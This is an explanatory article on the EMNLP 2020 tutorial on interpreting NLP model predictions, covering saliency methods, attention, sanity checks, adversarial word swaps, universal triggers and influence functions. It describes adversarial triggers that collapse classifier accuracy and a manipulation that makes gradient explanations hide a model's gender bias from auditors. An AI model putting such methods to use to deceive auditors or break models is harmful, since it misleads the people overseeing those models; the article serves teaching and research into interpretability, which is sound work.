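# EMNLP tutorials on interpreting the predictions of NLP models

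## What did the 2020 tutorial cover, and who gave it?

The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is a yearly conference on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies programs for handling human language. It began in 1996 as a small workshop. Dirk Hovy, the general chair of EMNLP (2025), counted more than 3,000 accepted papers that year, compared with 14 at the first meeting. The conference also offers tutorials, which are classes of about three hours that researchers teach to other researchers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the society behind the conference, wants the tutorials to help researchers understand the main scientific problems of an area and how tractable they are.

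At EMNLP 2020, Eric Wallace, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh taught a tutorial on methods for explaining why a language model gave a particular output. It took place on Zoom on 19 November, according to its web page, *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* (Wallace, Gardner and Singh, 2020). The organisers chose seven tutorials that year and labelled six, including this one, "cutting-edge". *The 2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing Tutorial Abstracts* (ACL, 2020) lists it from 15:00 to 19:30. The instructors had planned three hours of content and a thirty-minute break. The recording lasts 4 hours 27 minutes, according to Joachim Wagner, who watched it and wrote a detailed summary.

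### The instructors

Wallace was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took questions that a model answered correctly and repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the answer stayed the same. They could cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence even rose, from 0.78 to 0.91. Wallace later led the development of AllenNLP Interpret, a free toolkit for explaining the outputs of NLP models, with Gardner and Singh among his co-authors. The toolkit, described in *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), was meant to help developers asking "why did my model make this prediction?" Most existing code for such explanations dealt with images or worked for only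 one model or task.

The toolkit is built on a library that Gardner had designed at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. Gardner, Grus and colleagues (2018, *AllenNLP*) built the library because research code in the field was hard to run and debug, and so hard to extend that people tended to rewrite it. The library's models share common parts, including one that turns words into numbers, so researchers could later write an explanation method once and apply it to many models.

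Singh, an assistant professor at the University of California, Irvine, had helped invent LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that imitates a model's behaviour near one input with a much simpler model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tried it on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, a flaw that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

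### Accurate models that fail in odd ways

In their proceedings abstract for *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, Wallace, Gardner and Singh justify the tutorial by pointing to the failures of neural models. They grant that these models had become very accurate, but object that they fail in counterintuitive ways, reinforce racial biases and often solve tasks with "simple surface-level patterns".

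For surface patterns, they cite a study of textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To collect data for this task, researchers had shown crowd workers a sentence (the premise) and asked them to write three more (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of one large test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label would score 34%. This was possible because the workers' word choices hinted at the label. In false sentences, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", and also "cat", probably because so many of the premises were photo captions about dogs.

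To see whether serious models used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that the premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. One strong model scored 92.6% on the easy part and 71.3% on the hard part. It had therefore learned something beyond these clues, but its overall score of 85.8% overstated how well it could do the task.

The instructors cite *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) as an example of counterintuitive failure. Jia and Liang added one irrelevant sentence to the end of a paragraph and then asked a model about the paragraph. One model had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published models, the average score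 fell from 75% to 36%.

### Token, embedding, loss and gradient

The instructors expected their audience to know how neural networks represent words and compute gradients. A small example of sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) is enough to introduce the terms.

In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a short film review that calls the writing "second-rate" and the cast "great". A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their simple classifier counts three positive words and two negative ones, and uses four other features, such as the length of the review. It multiplies each feature by a weight, which is 2.5 for the count of positive words and −5.0 for the count of negative words. The total, 0.833, converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

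The loss measures how far this output is from a given label. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that label. The loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36, if the label is "positive" and −ln 0.30, or 1.2, if it is "negative".

The gradient is the set of rates at which the loss changes as each number is changed slightly. In training, those numbers are the weights, and the program adjusts them to reduce the loss. To explain a finished model, one keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. For this classifier, the rate for each feature is (predicted probability − label) × weight, where a positive label is 1. The rate is roughly −0.8 for the count of positive words and +1.5 for the count of negative words, so a small change in the negative count changes the loss about twice as much.

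These rates hold only for changes much smaller than adding a word. One more negative word in the review would raise the loss from 0.36 to about 4.2, but the gradient predicts a rise to only about 1.9.

A neural model works on embeddings instead of counts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, trace the idea to research in the 1950s that scored words for pleasantness, intensity and control, so that "heartbreak" became 2.5, 5.7, 3.6. Modern embeddings are much longer, and programs learn them from which words appear near each other in large bodies of text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a sentiment classifier can handle a word that was missing from its labelled reviews. The gradient for a token is therefore also a list, with one rate of change for each number in the embedding, and an explanation method has to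 reduce that list to a single score.

In their toolkit, Wallace and colleagues compute the loss against the model's own output rather than the correct answer, because they want to explain why the model answered as it did, whether or not it was right.

### Three other ways to study a model

The tutorial covered example-specific explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. The instructors first compared them with three alternatives.

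Dataset analysis shows what kinds of input a model fails on. A researcher sorts the model's errors into types or writes a "challenge" test set aimed at a suspected weakness. The hard subset of entailment examples serves the same purpose. It shows that a model generally relies on the wording of the hypothesis, but not whether the word "never" decided its prediction for a particular pair of sentences.

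Probing tests what information a model holds by checking whether some property, such as a word's part of speech, can be recovered from the model's embeddings. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it for a given output. The instructors referred their audience to another tutorial, given at the ACL conference earlier that year, for both probing and challenge sets.

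The remaining alternative is to have the model write its reasons in plain language, which can include reasons that don't appear in the input. *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a university lecture by Marasović that adapts many of the tutorial's slides, gives the example of a model that must choose where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The model picks "air" and adds that a frisbee is a disc designed for skimming through the air. Highlighting words in the question couldn't convey that. But nothing guarantees that the written reason played any part in producing the answer, a warning Wagner also records from the talk, and a plausible reason can easily mislead readers.

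An example-specific explanation starts from a single case, so it can reveal errors that people might not think to write a challenge set for. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, used their toolkit to find an entailment model that predicted a contradiction based on the word "politics" in the hypothesis.

### From input words to training data

In the outline, the instructors next explain why they rely mainly on gradients. Many researchers at the time preferred to display attention weights, but critics had recently disputed that these explain anything. Attention weights set how much a model draws on each token as it processes the others. Gradients are available for any neural model and easy to compute. Wallace and colleagues also call them "(largely) faithful" to the model's behaviour in the abstract. That claim seems stronger than the talk supported, since Wagner's notes on the basic gradient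 method include the remark that it does not work well in practice.

The longest part of the tutorial dealt with which parts of an input led to a prediction. Some methods produce saliency maps, which give every token a score. An example in the toolkit paper uses BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words. The sentence describes someone who "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", with the word for that person hidden. BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the saliency map marked "her" and "emergency" as the words that mattered. Other methods use perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input. One can drop a word and see how the model's confidence changes, or delete words until only those needed for the prediction are left. In a model that tags names, the words "in downtown" were enough to produce the label "location". The instructors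 also included adversarial inputs here, which are altered on purpose to change the answer.

After the break, the instructors covered two methods for finding global decision rules, which are patterns that push a model towards the same output on many inputs. Universal adversarial triggers are short phrases that usually cause a chosen prediction when inserted into any input. Anchors are words or phrases whose presence is enough to keep a prediction the same. Anchors are less global because, as Wagner points out, their rules apply only to inputs similar to the one being studied.

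The instructors then turned from the input to the training data, asking which examples caused a prediction. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. They therefore taught two ways of estimating the result, influence functions and representer points. Wagner singles out this kind of explanation as one a developer can act on, because it can point to faults in the data, whereas he describes adversarial changes to an input as "rarely actionable".

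### The code session

In the abstract, the instructors promised to walk through source code using AllenNLP Interpret, with a sentiment classifier and BERT as examples. But according to Wagner's summary of the video, they advised people to write the methods themselves, arguing that this is easy enough, gives full flexibility, and avoids having to learn someone else's interface.

The talk was closer to the plan than it sounds. Wagner reports that gradient methods require one function that turns the model's output into a label, and another that computes the loss for that label and collects the gradients at the embedding layer. The toolkit is built around the same two functions, so the audience in effect learned to build a small, standalone version of it. For methods that only change the input and watch the output, the instructors discussed just the function that generates the changed inputs.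 They gave no code for tracing predictions to training data.

### Five open problems

The abstract ends with five areas for future research:

1. Evaluation. There is no known true explanation to compare a proposed one with, so it is unclear what a good score would even mean.
2. Robustness and faithfulness. An explanation may misrepresent what the model relied on, and somebody can manipulate it on purpose.
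3. Tasks beyond classification. Most methods assume that the model picks one label from a short list, which is no help with a translated paragraph.
4. Human users. People have to read these explanations, and the instructors wanted them to be interactive and open to customisation.
5. Large pretrained models. BERT and its successors were changing the field, and nobody knew how well the existing methods would carry over.

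In the talk, the instructors added a problem that comes before all of these, which is how to define interpretability. They advised starting with the purpose, since different purposes lead to different definitions, and a project whose test scores already match its aims may need no explanations. To evaluate explanations, they recommended trials with people. Researchers can count the errors that users find in a model with and without explanations, measure how well people and a model do a task together, or test how well people learn to predict the model's answers. The instructors also proposed a more demanding comparison, which checks whether an explanation helps users more than seeing only the model's confidence.

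## Which words led the model to its prediction?

Wagner's notes on the tutorial include the review "The movie was mediocre, maybe even bad." If either "mediocre" or "bad" is removed, the model still has the other negative word, which makes it hard to tell how much each one mattered.

A simplified model lets us state the problem exactly. Let a be 1 if "mediocre" is present and 0 if it has been removed, and define b the same way for "bad". Suppose the model's negative score is min(1, a + b). The score is 1 if the review has either word or both, and 0 if it has neither. The tutorial's main methods give different answers for this review, even though we know exactly how the model works.

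### Six methods, one review

The simplest method is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's prediction. In our review, a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either word doesn't change the score, and both words get a gradient of 0.

For a real language model, a token's gradient is a vector, and Marasović's slides give several ways to turn it into one score, such as adding up its numbers or taking its length. Feng and colleagues multiply each number by the matching number in the token's embedding and add the products. This estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, a rough stand-in for deleting the word.

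Gradient maps tend to be noisy. The remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017) is to make many copies of the input, add random noise to each, and average the gradients:

score = (1/N) × sum of the gradients at (input + noise)

The result depends on the standard deviation of the noise, which the user has to pick. In our example, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a + b practically never falls below 1, and both words still get 0. With 0.5, a + b falls below 1 in about 8% of copies, so each word gets about 0.08.

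Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any content. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

score = (input − baseline) × average gradient along the line

If the baseline is the empty review and both words grow together from 0 to 1, the negative score rises until each word is at one half, then stays flat. The gradient for each word is 1 until that point and 0 after it, so each word gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full difference in negative score between the empty review and the real one. Durrett's university lecture *Interpretability* uses the same "A or B" case to motivate this method.

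Leave-one-out is the most direct approach, since it only drops a word and compares the model's confidence in its original label:

score = confidence with the word − confidence without it

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied leave-one-out to words, phrases and numbers inside the model. In Durrett's example, a model is 97% confident that "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!" is negative. Without "not", its confidence falls to 80%. In our review, deleting either word leaves the model's score at 1, so leave-one-out gives both words an importance of 0.

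LIME deletes several words at once. Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh, in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, another tutorial from 2020, break it into five steps:

1. Make variants of the input, for text usually by dropping words.
2. Run the model on each variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results.
5. Read the importance of each word from the simple model.

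Our review has four variants, with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, so each word gets 0.5. The fit is off by 0.25 on every variant, because a linear model can't match a score that rises with the first word added but not the second. The word scores also depend on the weighting in step 3. If the full review has weight 1, each one-word variant ½ and the empty review ¼, each word gets only a third. As the weight of the empty review approaches zero, the word scores do too, and LIME's result approaches that of leave-one-out.

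Input reduction, the method that cut the question about Tesla to "did", recomputes the scores after each deletion. Here "mediocre" and "bad" tie at 0, so the method deletes one of them. The other then has the whole score, and the process stops. Which word remains depends only on how the program breaks ties.

### Why the answers differ

These results are all correct calculations of different things. The gradient and leave-one-out measure the effect of a single change to the full review. Integrated gradients and LIME divide the words' combined effect among the individual words. Input reduction finds a set of words that is enough by itself to produce the same prediction.

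A developer who mistakes one kind of answer for another could wrongly conclude from the two zeros that the model ignores "bad", or from the 0.5 that deleting "bad" halves the score. Trying every combination of deletions would settle the matter, but a twenty-word sentence has more than a million, and Wagner notes that there are often too many to try.

### The dispute over attention

The instructors preferred gradients to attention weights partly because they considered gradients "(largely) faithful". *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls et al., 2020) gives the usual reasons for this view. Gradients depend on all of a model's parameters, describe a linear model perfectly, and closely approximate any other model near the given input. In our example, the gradient does closely approximate the model near the input, but it doesn't show what happens when both words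 are removed.

Attention weights are easy to read as a saliency map because every token gets a weight and the weights add up to 1. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this reading is justified, mostly on recurrent networks, which process text word by word and were common before BERT. (This is Byron Wallace, not the tutorial's Eric Wallace.)

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as gradients did. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a simpler model that handles each word separately, the average for film reviews was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement, since each position already holds information from other words by the time the model assigns attention.

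They then changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found a very different set of weights that stressed "was" and gave the same output. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading. But in hospital notes that the model classified as describing diabetic patients, a few words were strong evidence, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

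Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the ranking results convincing but rejected the argument from altered weights. Attention weights come from a part of the model that was trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The model also reduces an average film review in the data, which has 179 tokens, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number.

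Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested models that were forced to spread attention evenly. On two news datasets, these models scored almost as well as models with learned attention (0.960 instead of 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect). Attention could not explain much there, because the models did not need it. For other datasets, they gave the learned weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context. On film reviews this model scored 0.905, against 0.863 when all words counted equally. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The learned weights therefore held information about which words matter, although on one medical dataset the alternative weights did just as well.

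Much of the dispute is about whether a prediction can have more than one correct explanation. For example, if "mediocre" and "bad" are each enough for the full score, pointing to only one of them is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace allow for this possibility, but think a model should then highlight every plausible explanation. Both sides accept that attention often gives different results from gradients and leave-one-out, so it cannot substitute for them. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* described the wider debate as unlikely to end soon.

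### Testing whether the maps follow the model

Gradients also have problems. Feng and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the words left after input reduction. They took 200 correctly answered examples from each of three tasks and showed crowd workers either the original or the reduced version. On reading comprehension, workers scored 81 with the original versions and 32 with the reduced ones, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. When workers compared the reduced questions with questions randomly cut to the same length, they preferred each almost equally often.

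One reduction began with the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a passage that names two teams. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, so it was removed first. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model stayed confident and correct. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the interpretation method, since neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. When they retrained the model to be unsure about reduced questions, its accuracy held steady and the average length of a reduced question rose from 2.3 words to 5.0.

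This is a problem for every method that deletes words, because the deletions produce odd sentences, and the model's confidence on odd sentences may reveal little about how it handles normal ones.

A more basic check is whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A map that explains what a model has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without any model.

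With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once. Someone judging by eye could have missed the change. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on shuffled labels, so the models could only memorize individual examples. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps again changed substantially.

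*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task, which limits what one can conclude from them. On tasks built so that different models had to rely on different objects, guided backpropagation also passed. Passing never proved that a map is right, and this result makes failing weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

A month before the tutorial, Wang and colleagues, including Eric Wallace and Singh, reported that a developer who wants to mislead can alter a BERT model so that its gradients point to irrelevant words while its predictions barely change. On film-review sentences, the altered model gave the same label as the original 99% of the time, but the plain gradient ranked the first word as most important in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8%. SmoothGrad did no better. Integrated gradients held up well, with an increase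 from 2.2% to 2.8%, though a stronger version of the manipulation raised the figure to 48%.

Wang and colleagues also tried this manipulation on a deliberately biased model that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians. Before the manipulation, the plain gradient gave words such as "he" and "her" 15% more importance than the average token. Afterwards it gave them 56% less, which would hide the bias from an auditor. Integrated gradients still exposed it. They recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. LIME doesn't use gradients, so this manipulation doesn't affect it, but other researchers had already found ways to fool LIME.

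*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for caution about integrated gradients, even though the method looked like the safe choice in the previous study. The paper's theorem covers methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, and if a model is a sum of separate parts, each input's score must depend only on its own part. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

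Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, no rule based on such scores can guarantee better results than guessing when predicting whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. For example, if a model has a single input, integrated gradients returns the output at that input minus the output at the baseline, whether the output is rising, flat or falling at that point.

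This is a worst-case result, so they also tested ordinary trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets was text. The theorem also assumes inputs that can take many values, whereas a word is either present or absent, so it applies more naturally to small shifts in an embedding than to deleting a word.

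*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related limit for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs rather than individual ones. Group scores would suit our review, where "mediocre" and "bad" together account for the whole score.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on many changed inputs. This can take many runs, roughly 20,000 in their example of checking whether a model reacts to ten pixels. For text, a few well-chosen changes can be informative. Durrett describes a model that was asked whether two films were both documentaries and answered "yes". It still answered "yes" when researchers changed the word "documentary" to "romance" in either or both of the films' descriptions, although the saliency map might suggest that it had relied on those words.

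### Tests on large language models

These experiments are dated because they used image classifiers or language models that are tiny by current standards, but the methods are still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes gradient-times-input and occlusion, a form of leave-one-out, in an evaluation on six large language models. Researchers now usually score each prompt token by its effect on the probability of the text that the model generates.

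Researchers mostly check token importance scores by deleting tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two such tests and applies them to models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The "disruption" test blanks out the highest-scoring tokens, which should sharply reduce the probability of the correct next token. The "recovery" test blanks out all the other tokens instead, which should leave that probability about the same.

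Our review shows why the recovery and disruption tests can disagree. Suppose a method ranks "bad" as the top word. It passes the recovery test because keeping only "bad" preserves the full score, but it fails the disruption test because removing only "bad" changes nothing. Any other method would also fail if it could remove only one word, because, as with leave-one-out, removing any single word leaves the score unchanged. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds a similar split in practice. Some methods pick out a small set of tokens that is sufficient, while others cover the evidence more broadly, and which methods score well depends on the measure. The paper also adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of the input, since otherwise a method could do well simply by keeping more.

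*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports the clearest recent gains. It builds a graph from the scores of an existing method. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, the graph beat the plain versions of five methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. These gains are relative to older scores on deletion tests, so they don't measure how close the new scores are to the truth.

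*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that better scoring cannot fix the standard methods. It sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the model must be able to handle the changed input properly. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people care about whole words. Deletion methods fail the second because the model never trained on text with missing words. The paper proposes including such text in training, which means planning for explanations before building the model. I think its diagnosis fits the older results, since the first failure occurred with the two negative words and the second with "Broncos".

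### Do the explanations help people?

The instructors recommended trials with people because a faithful map can still be useless to the person reading it. According to Wagner's notes, when people look for a model's errors, researchers should also count how many of those errors a developer would know how to fix. When people work on a task with a model, it is worth comparing the team with the person alone and the model alone. Wagner also records that trials up to then had some impressive successes, but that in others explanations misled people or gave them too much to take in.

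Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and others in which explanations gave people limited help in predicting how a model would answer questions about pictures. Durrett also points out that people don't really need to predict a model's output, so success at this may not carry over to anything practical.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether attention maps make people trust and rely on a model more. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, which removes the main objection to attention maps, but the maps still did not work as explanations. Trust is a questionable target, because people should trust a model less when it is wrong.

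Working with a model is closer to real use. Durrett describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2020) in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The model gave them its answer and highlighted words that supported it and words that might count against it. The explanations helped people slightly, but the model alone still did better. Durrett adds that few studies of people working with models have found a clear benefit from explanations.

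## What do adversarial inputs and training examples show about a prediction?

Adversarial inputs show which changes to an input would give a different answer, whereas saliency maps score the words already in it. If replacing one word turns a positive prediction into a negative one, that word mattered, at least in that sentence.

### Swapping one word

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a twenty-word sentence allows about 600,000 single-word swaps, and running the model on each would be slow. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every swap from a single gradient. Replacing a token changes its embedding from e to e′, so the loss changes by roughly

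(e′ − e)·∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's embedding, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. To break a correct prediction, the program picks the e′ that gives the highest value. Suppose e is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). A word at (2, 1) would change the loss by about −1.5 and a word at (0, −1) by about +1.5, so the program picks the second word. The estimate can be wrong when a swap changes the embedding a lot, so the program still has to run the model on the new sentence to see whether the answer changed.

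Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly replaced letters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday made a news classifier switch from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. Replacing whole words is harder, because a model should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad". They therefore required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace very common words. With these limits, one or two replacements made a sentiment model misclassify 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one of them, "good" became "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable".

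Without such rules, the swaps often make no sense. In an example Wallace and colleagues show from their toolkit, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" in "I would recommend it to anyone!" turns the prediction negative.

The instructors' own assessment of the method was mixed. In a case Wagner found helpful, a model had to fill in a missing pronoun, and the method replaced "doctor" with "woman", which suggests a link between occupation and gender. In an unhelpful case, a film review called the stunts "tony hawk-style", and the method replaced "tony" with "cookie-cutter". The method may still have identified a useful part of the review, since the toolkit paper attributes a sentiment model's wrong answer to the same phrase, but the replacement word doesn't show a developer what to fix.

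A later method gets more readable edits by having a second language model write them. Marasović developed it with Ross and Peters in 2021 and describes it in her lecture. The program hides the words with the largest gradients and has the second model fill the gaps, given the desired answer. The program then searches for the smallest edit that makes the explained model give that answer. Given a story about a visit, the explained model answered that the guests would travel "by train". To change the answer to "on foot", the program replaced "the train station" with "your home on foot". The edit is easy to understand, but it depends partly on what the second model tends to write.

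### Rules that cover many inputs

A swap in one sentence tells us little about other sentences. Anchors are rules that should also hold for similar inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, judge each rule by two numbers:

precision = probability that an altered input gets the original prediction, given that it satisfies the rule

coverage = probability that an altered input satisfies the rule

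The anchors method alters a text input by replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is very likely to be at least 0.95, and the method selects the anchor with the highest coverage. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time, testing the candidates on altered inputs and keeping the ten best.

For "This movie is not bad", the model predicts "positive", and the anchor is "not" and "bad" together. LIME gives each word its own weight, so a reader might conclude that the model generally treats "not" as favourable, although it treats "not good" as negative. The anchor applies only to sentences that contain both words. But a prediction can have several anchors, as in the earlier review, where "mediocre" and "bad" are each an anchor.

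Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers on new cases, or to choose "I don't know". For a model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, the students' predictions were right 55% of the time without explanations, 68% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. However, they answered in only 43% of cases with the anchor, against 89% with LIME, so much of the benefit came from knowing when not to guess. After two explanations, LIME was slightly ahead on this task (90% against 87%), while anchors were far ahead on a task about former prisoners (96% against 73%). The study used tables of personal data and questions about pictures, so it doesn't show how well anchors work for reviews or longer texts.

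Anchors are least useful when the model has low confidence in its prediction. In one case the model was 57% confident that a man earned over $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of his twelve recorded attributes, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

Universal adversarial triggers are phrases that can change a model's predictions on many different inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) find them by first putting a filler such as "the" in front of each input in a batch. They average the gradient over the batch and use the HotFlip estimate to find the replacement that most reduces the loss for the label they want, then repeat with new batches. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut one sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

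The effect was much larger in textual entailment. Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" in front of each hypothesis that followed from its premise. One model's accuracy on these examples fell from 89.5% to 0.03%, and another's from 89.5% to 0.15%. A third model, which they had not used in the search, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. "Championship" also brought all three models below 1%, so the effect is not limited to words like "nobody" that can change what the sentence means.

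Wallace and colleagues connect this to the hints that crowd workers had left in the data. They ranked words by how strongly each was associated with a label in the training set, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. They also took words from the top of the ranking instead of searching for triggers. Adding one of these words, "tv", to the hypotheses cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples to 1.45%. *MINIMAL* (2021) supports this account, since triggers found from hypotheses alone worked as well as those found from whole sentence pairs.

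The hints are probably only part of the explanation, though. A later paper with a similar title, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), compares the search with random words. The random word "sisters" cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91% to 0.6%, and the word found by the search cut it to 0.1%. Perhaps the model treats any unexpected word in the hypothesis as a sign that the premise doesn't support it. This would also fit the original triggers' weaker effect on contradiction examples, where they lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models favour entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap.

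Unlike most single swaps, a trigger can point to a way to fix the model. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) describes training a model further on data in which the trigger words are spread evenly across the labels, so that the words no longer favor any one label. This made the model more resistant to attack.

### From a prediction back to the training data

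Triggers suggest that a habit came from the training data, but they don't identify the examples responsible. For that, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. The gradients in it are with respect to the model's parameters, not the input, and the derivation has four steps:

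1. After training, the average training loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero.
2. Give one training example a small extra weight ε. The parameters then shift by some amount Δ to a new minimum. There, the gradient of the average loss and ε·∇L(train) add up to zero.
3. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about H·Δ. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. So H·Δ + ε·∇L(train) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹·∇L(train).
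4. The shift changes the test loss by about ∇L(test)·Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence per unit of extra weight:

influence = −∇L(test)·H⁻¹·∇L(train)

Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n.

In an example with a single-parameter model, the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error, so the best parameter is the mean, 3. For a test value of 5, the loss is ½ × 2² = 2 and the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2. The gradient for the training value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1, so the influence of that value is −(−2 × 1 × −3) = −6. Multiplying by −1/3 gives a predicted rise in test loss of 2 when 6 is removed from the training data.

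Retraining without the 6 gives a mean of 1.5 and a test loss of ½ × 3.5² = 6.125, a rise of 4.125. The same calculation works for the other two values:

| Value removed | Predicted change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.33 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.875 |
| 6 | +2 | +4.125 |

The formula gets every sign and the order right but underestimates the sizes for two reasons. First, it predicts that the mean falls by 1 instead of 1.5, because H still includes the removed example. Second, it treats the test loss as a straight line, although the loss gets steeper as the mean moves away from 5. With the correct shift of 1.5, the straight line would give a rise of 3, and the curve adds the other 1.125. Both errors become small when the removed example is one of thousands.

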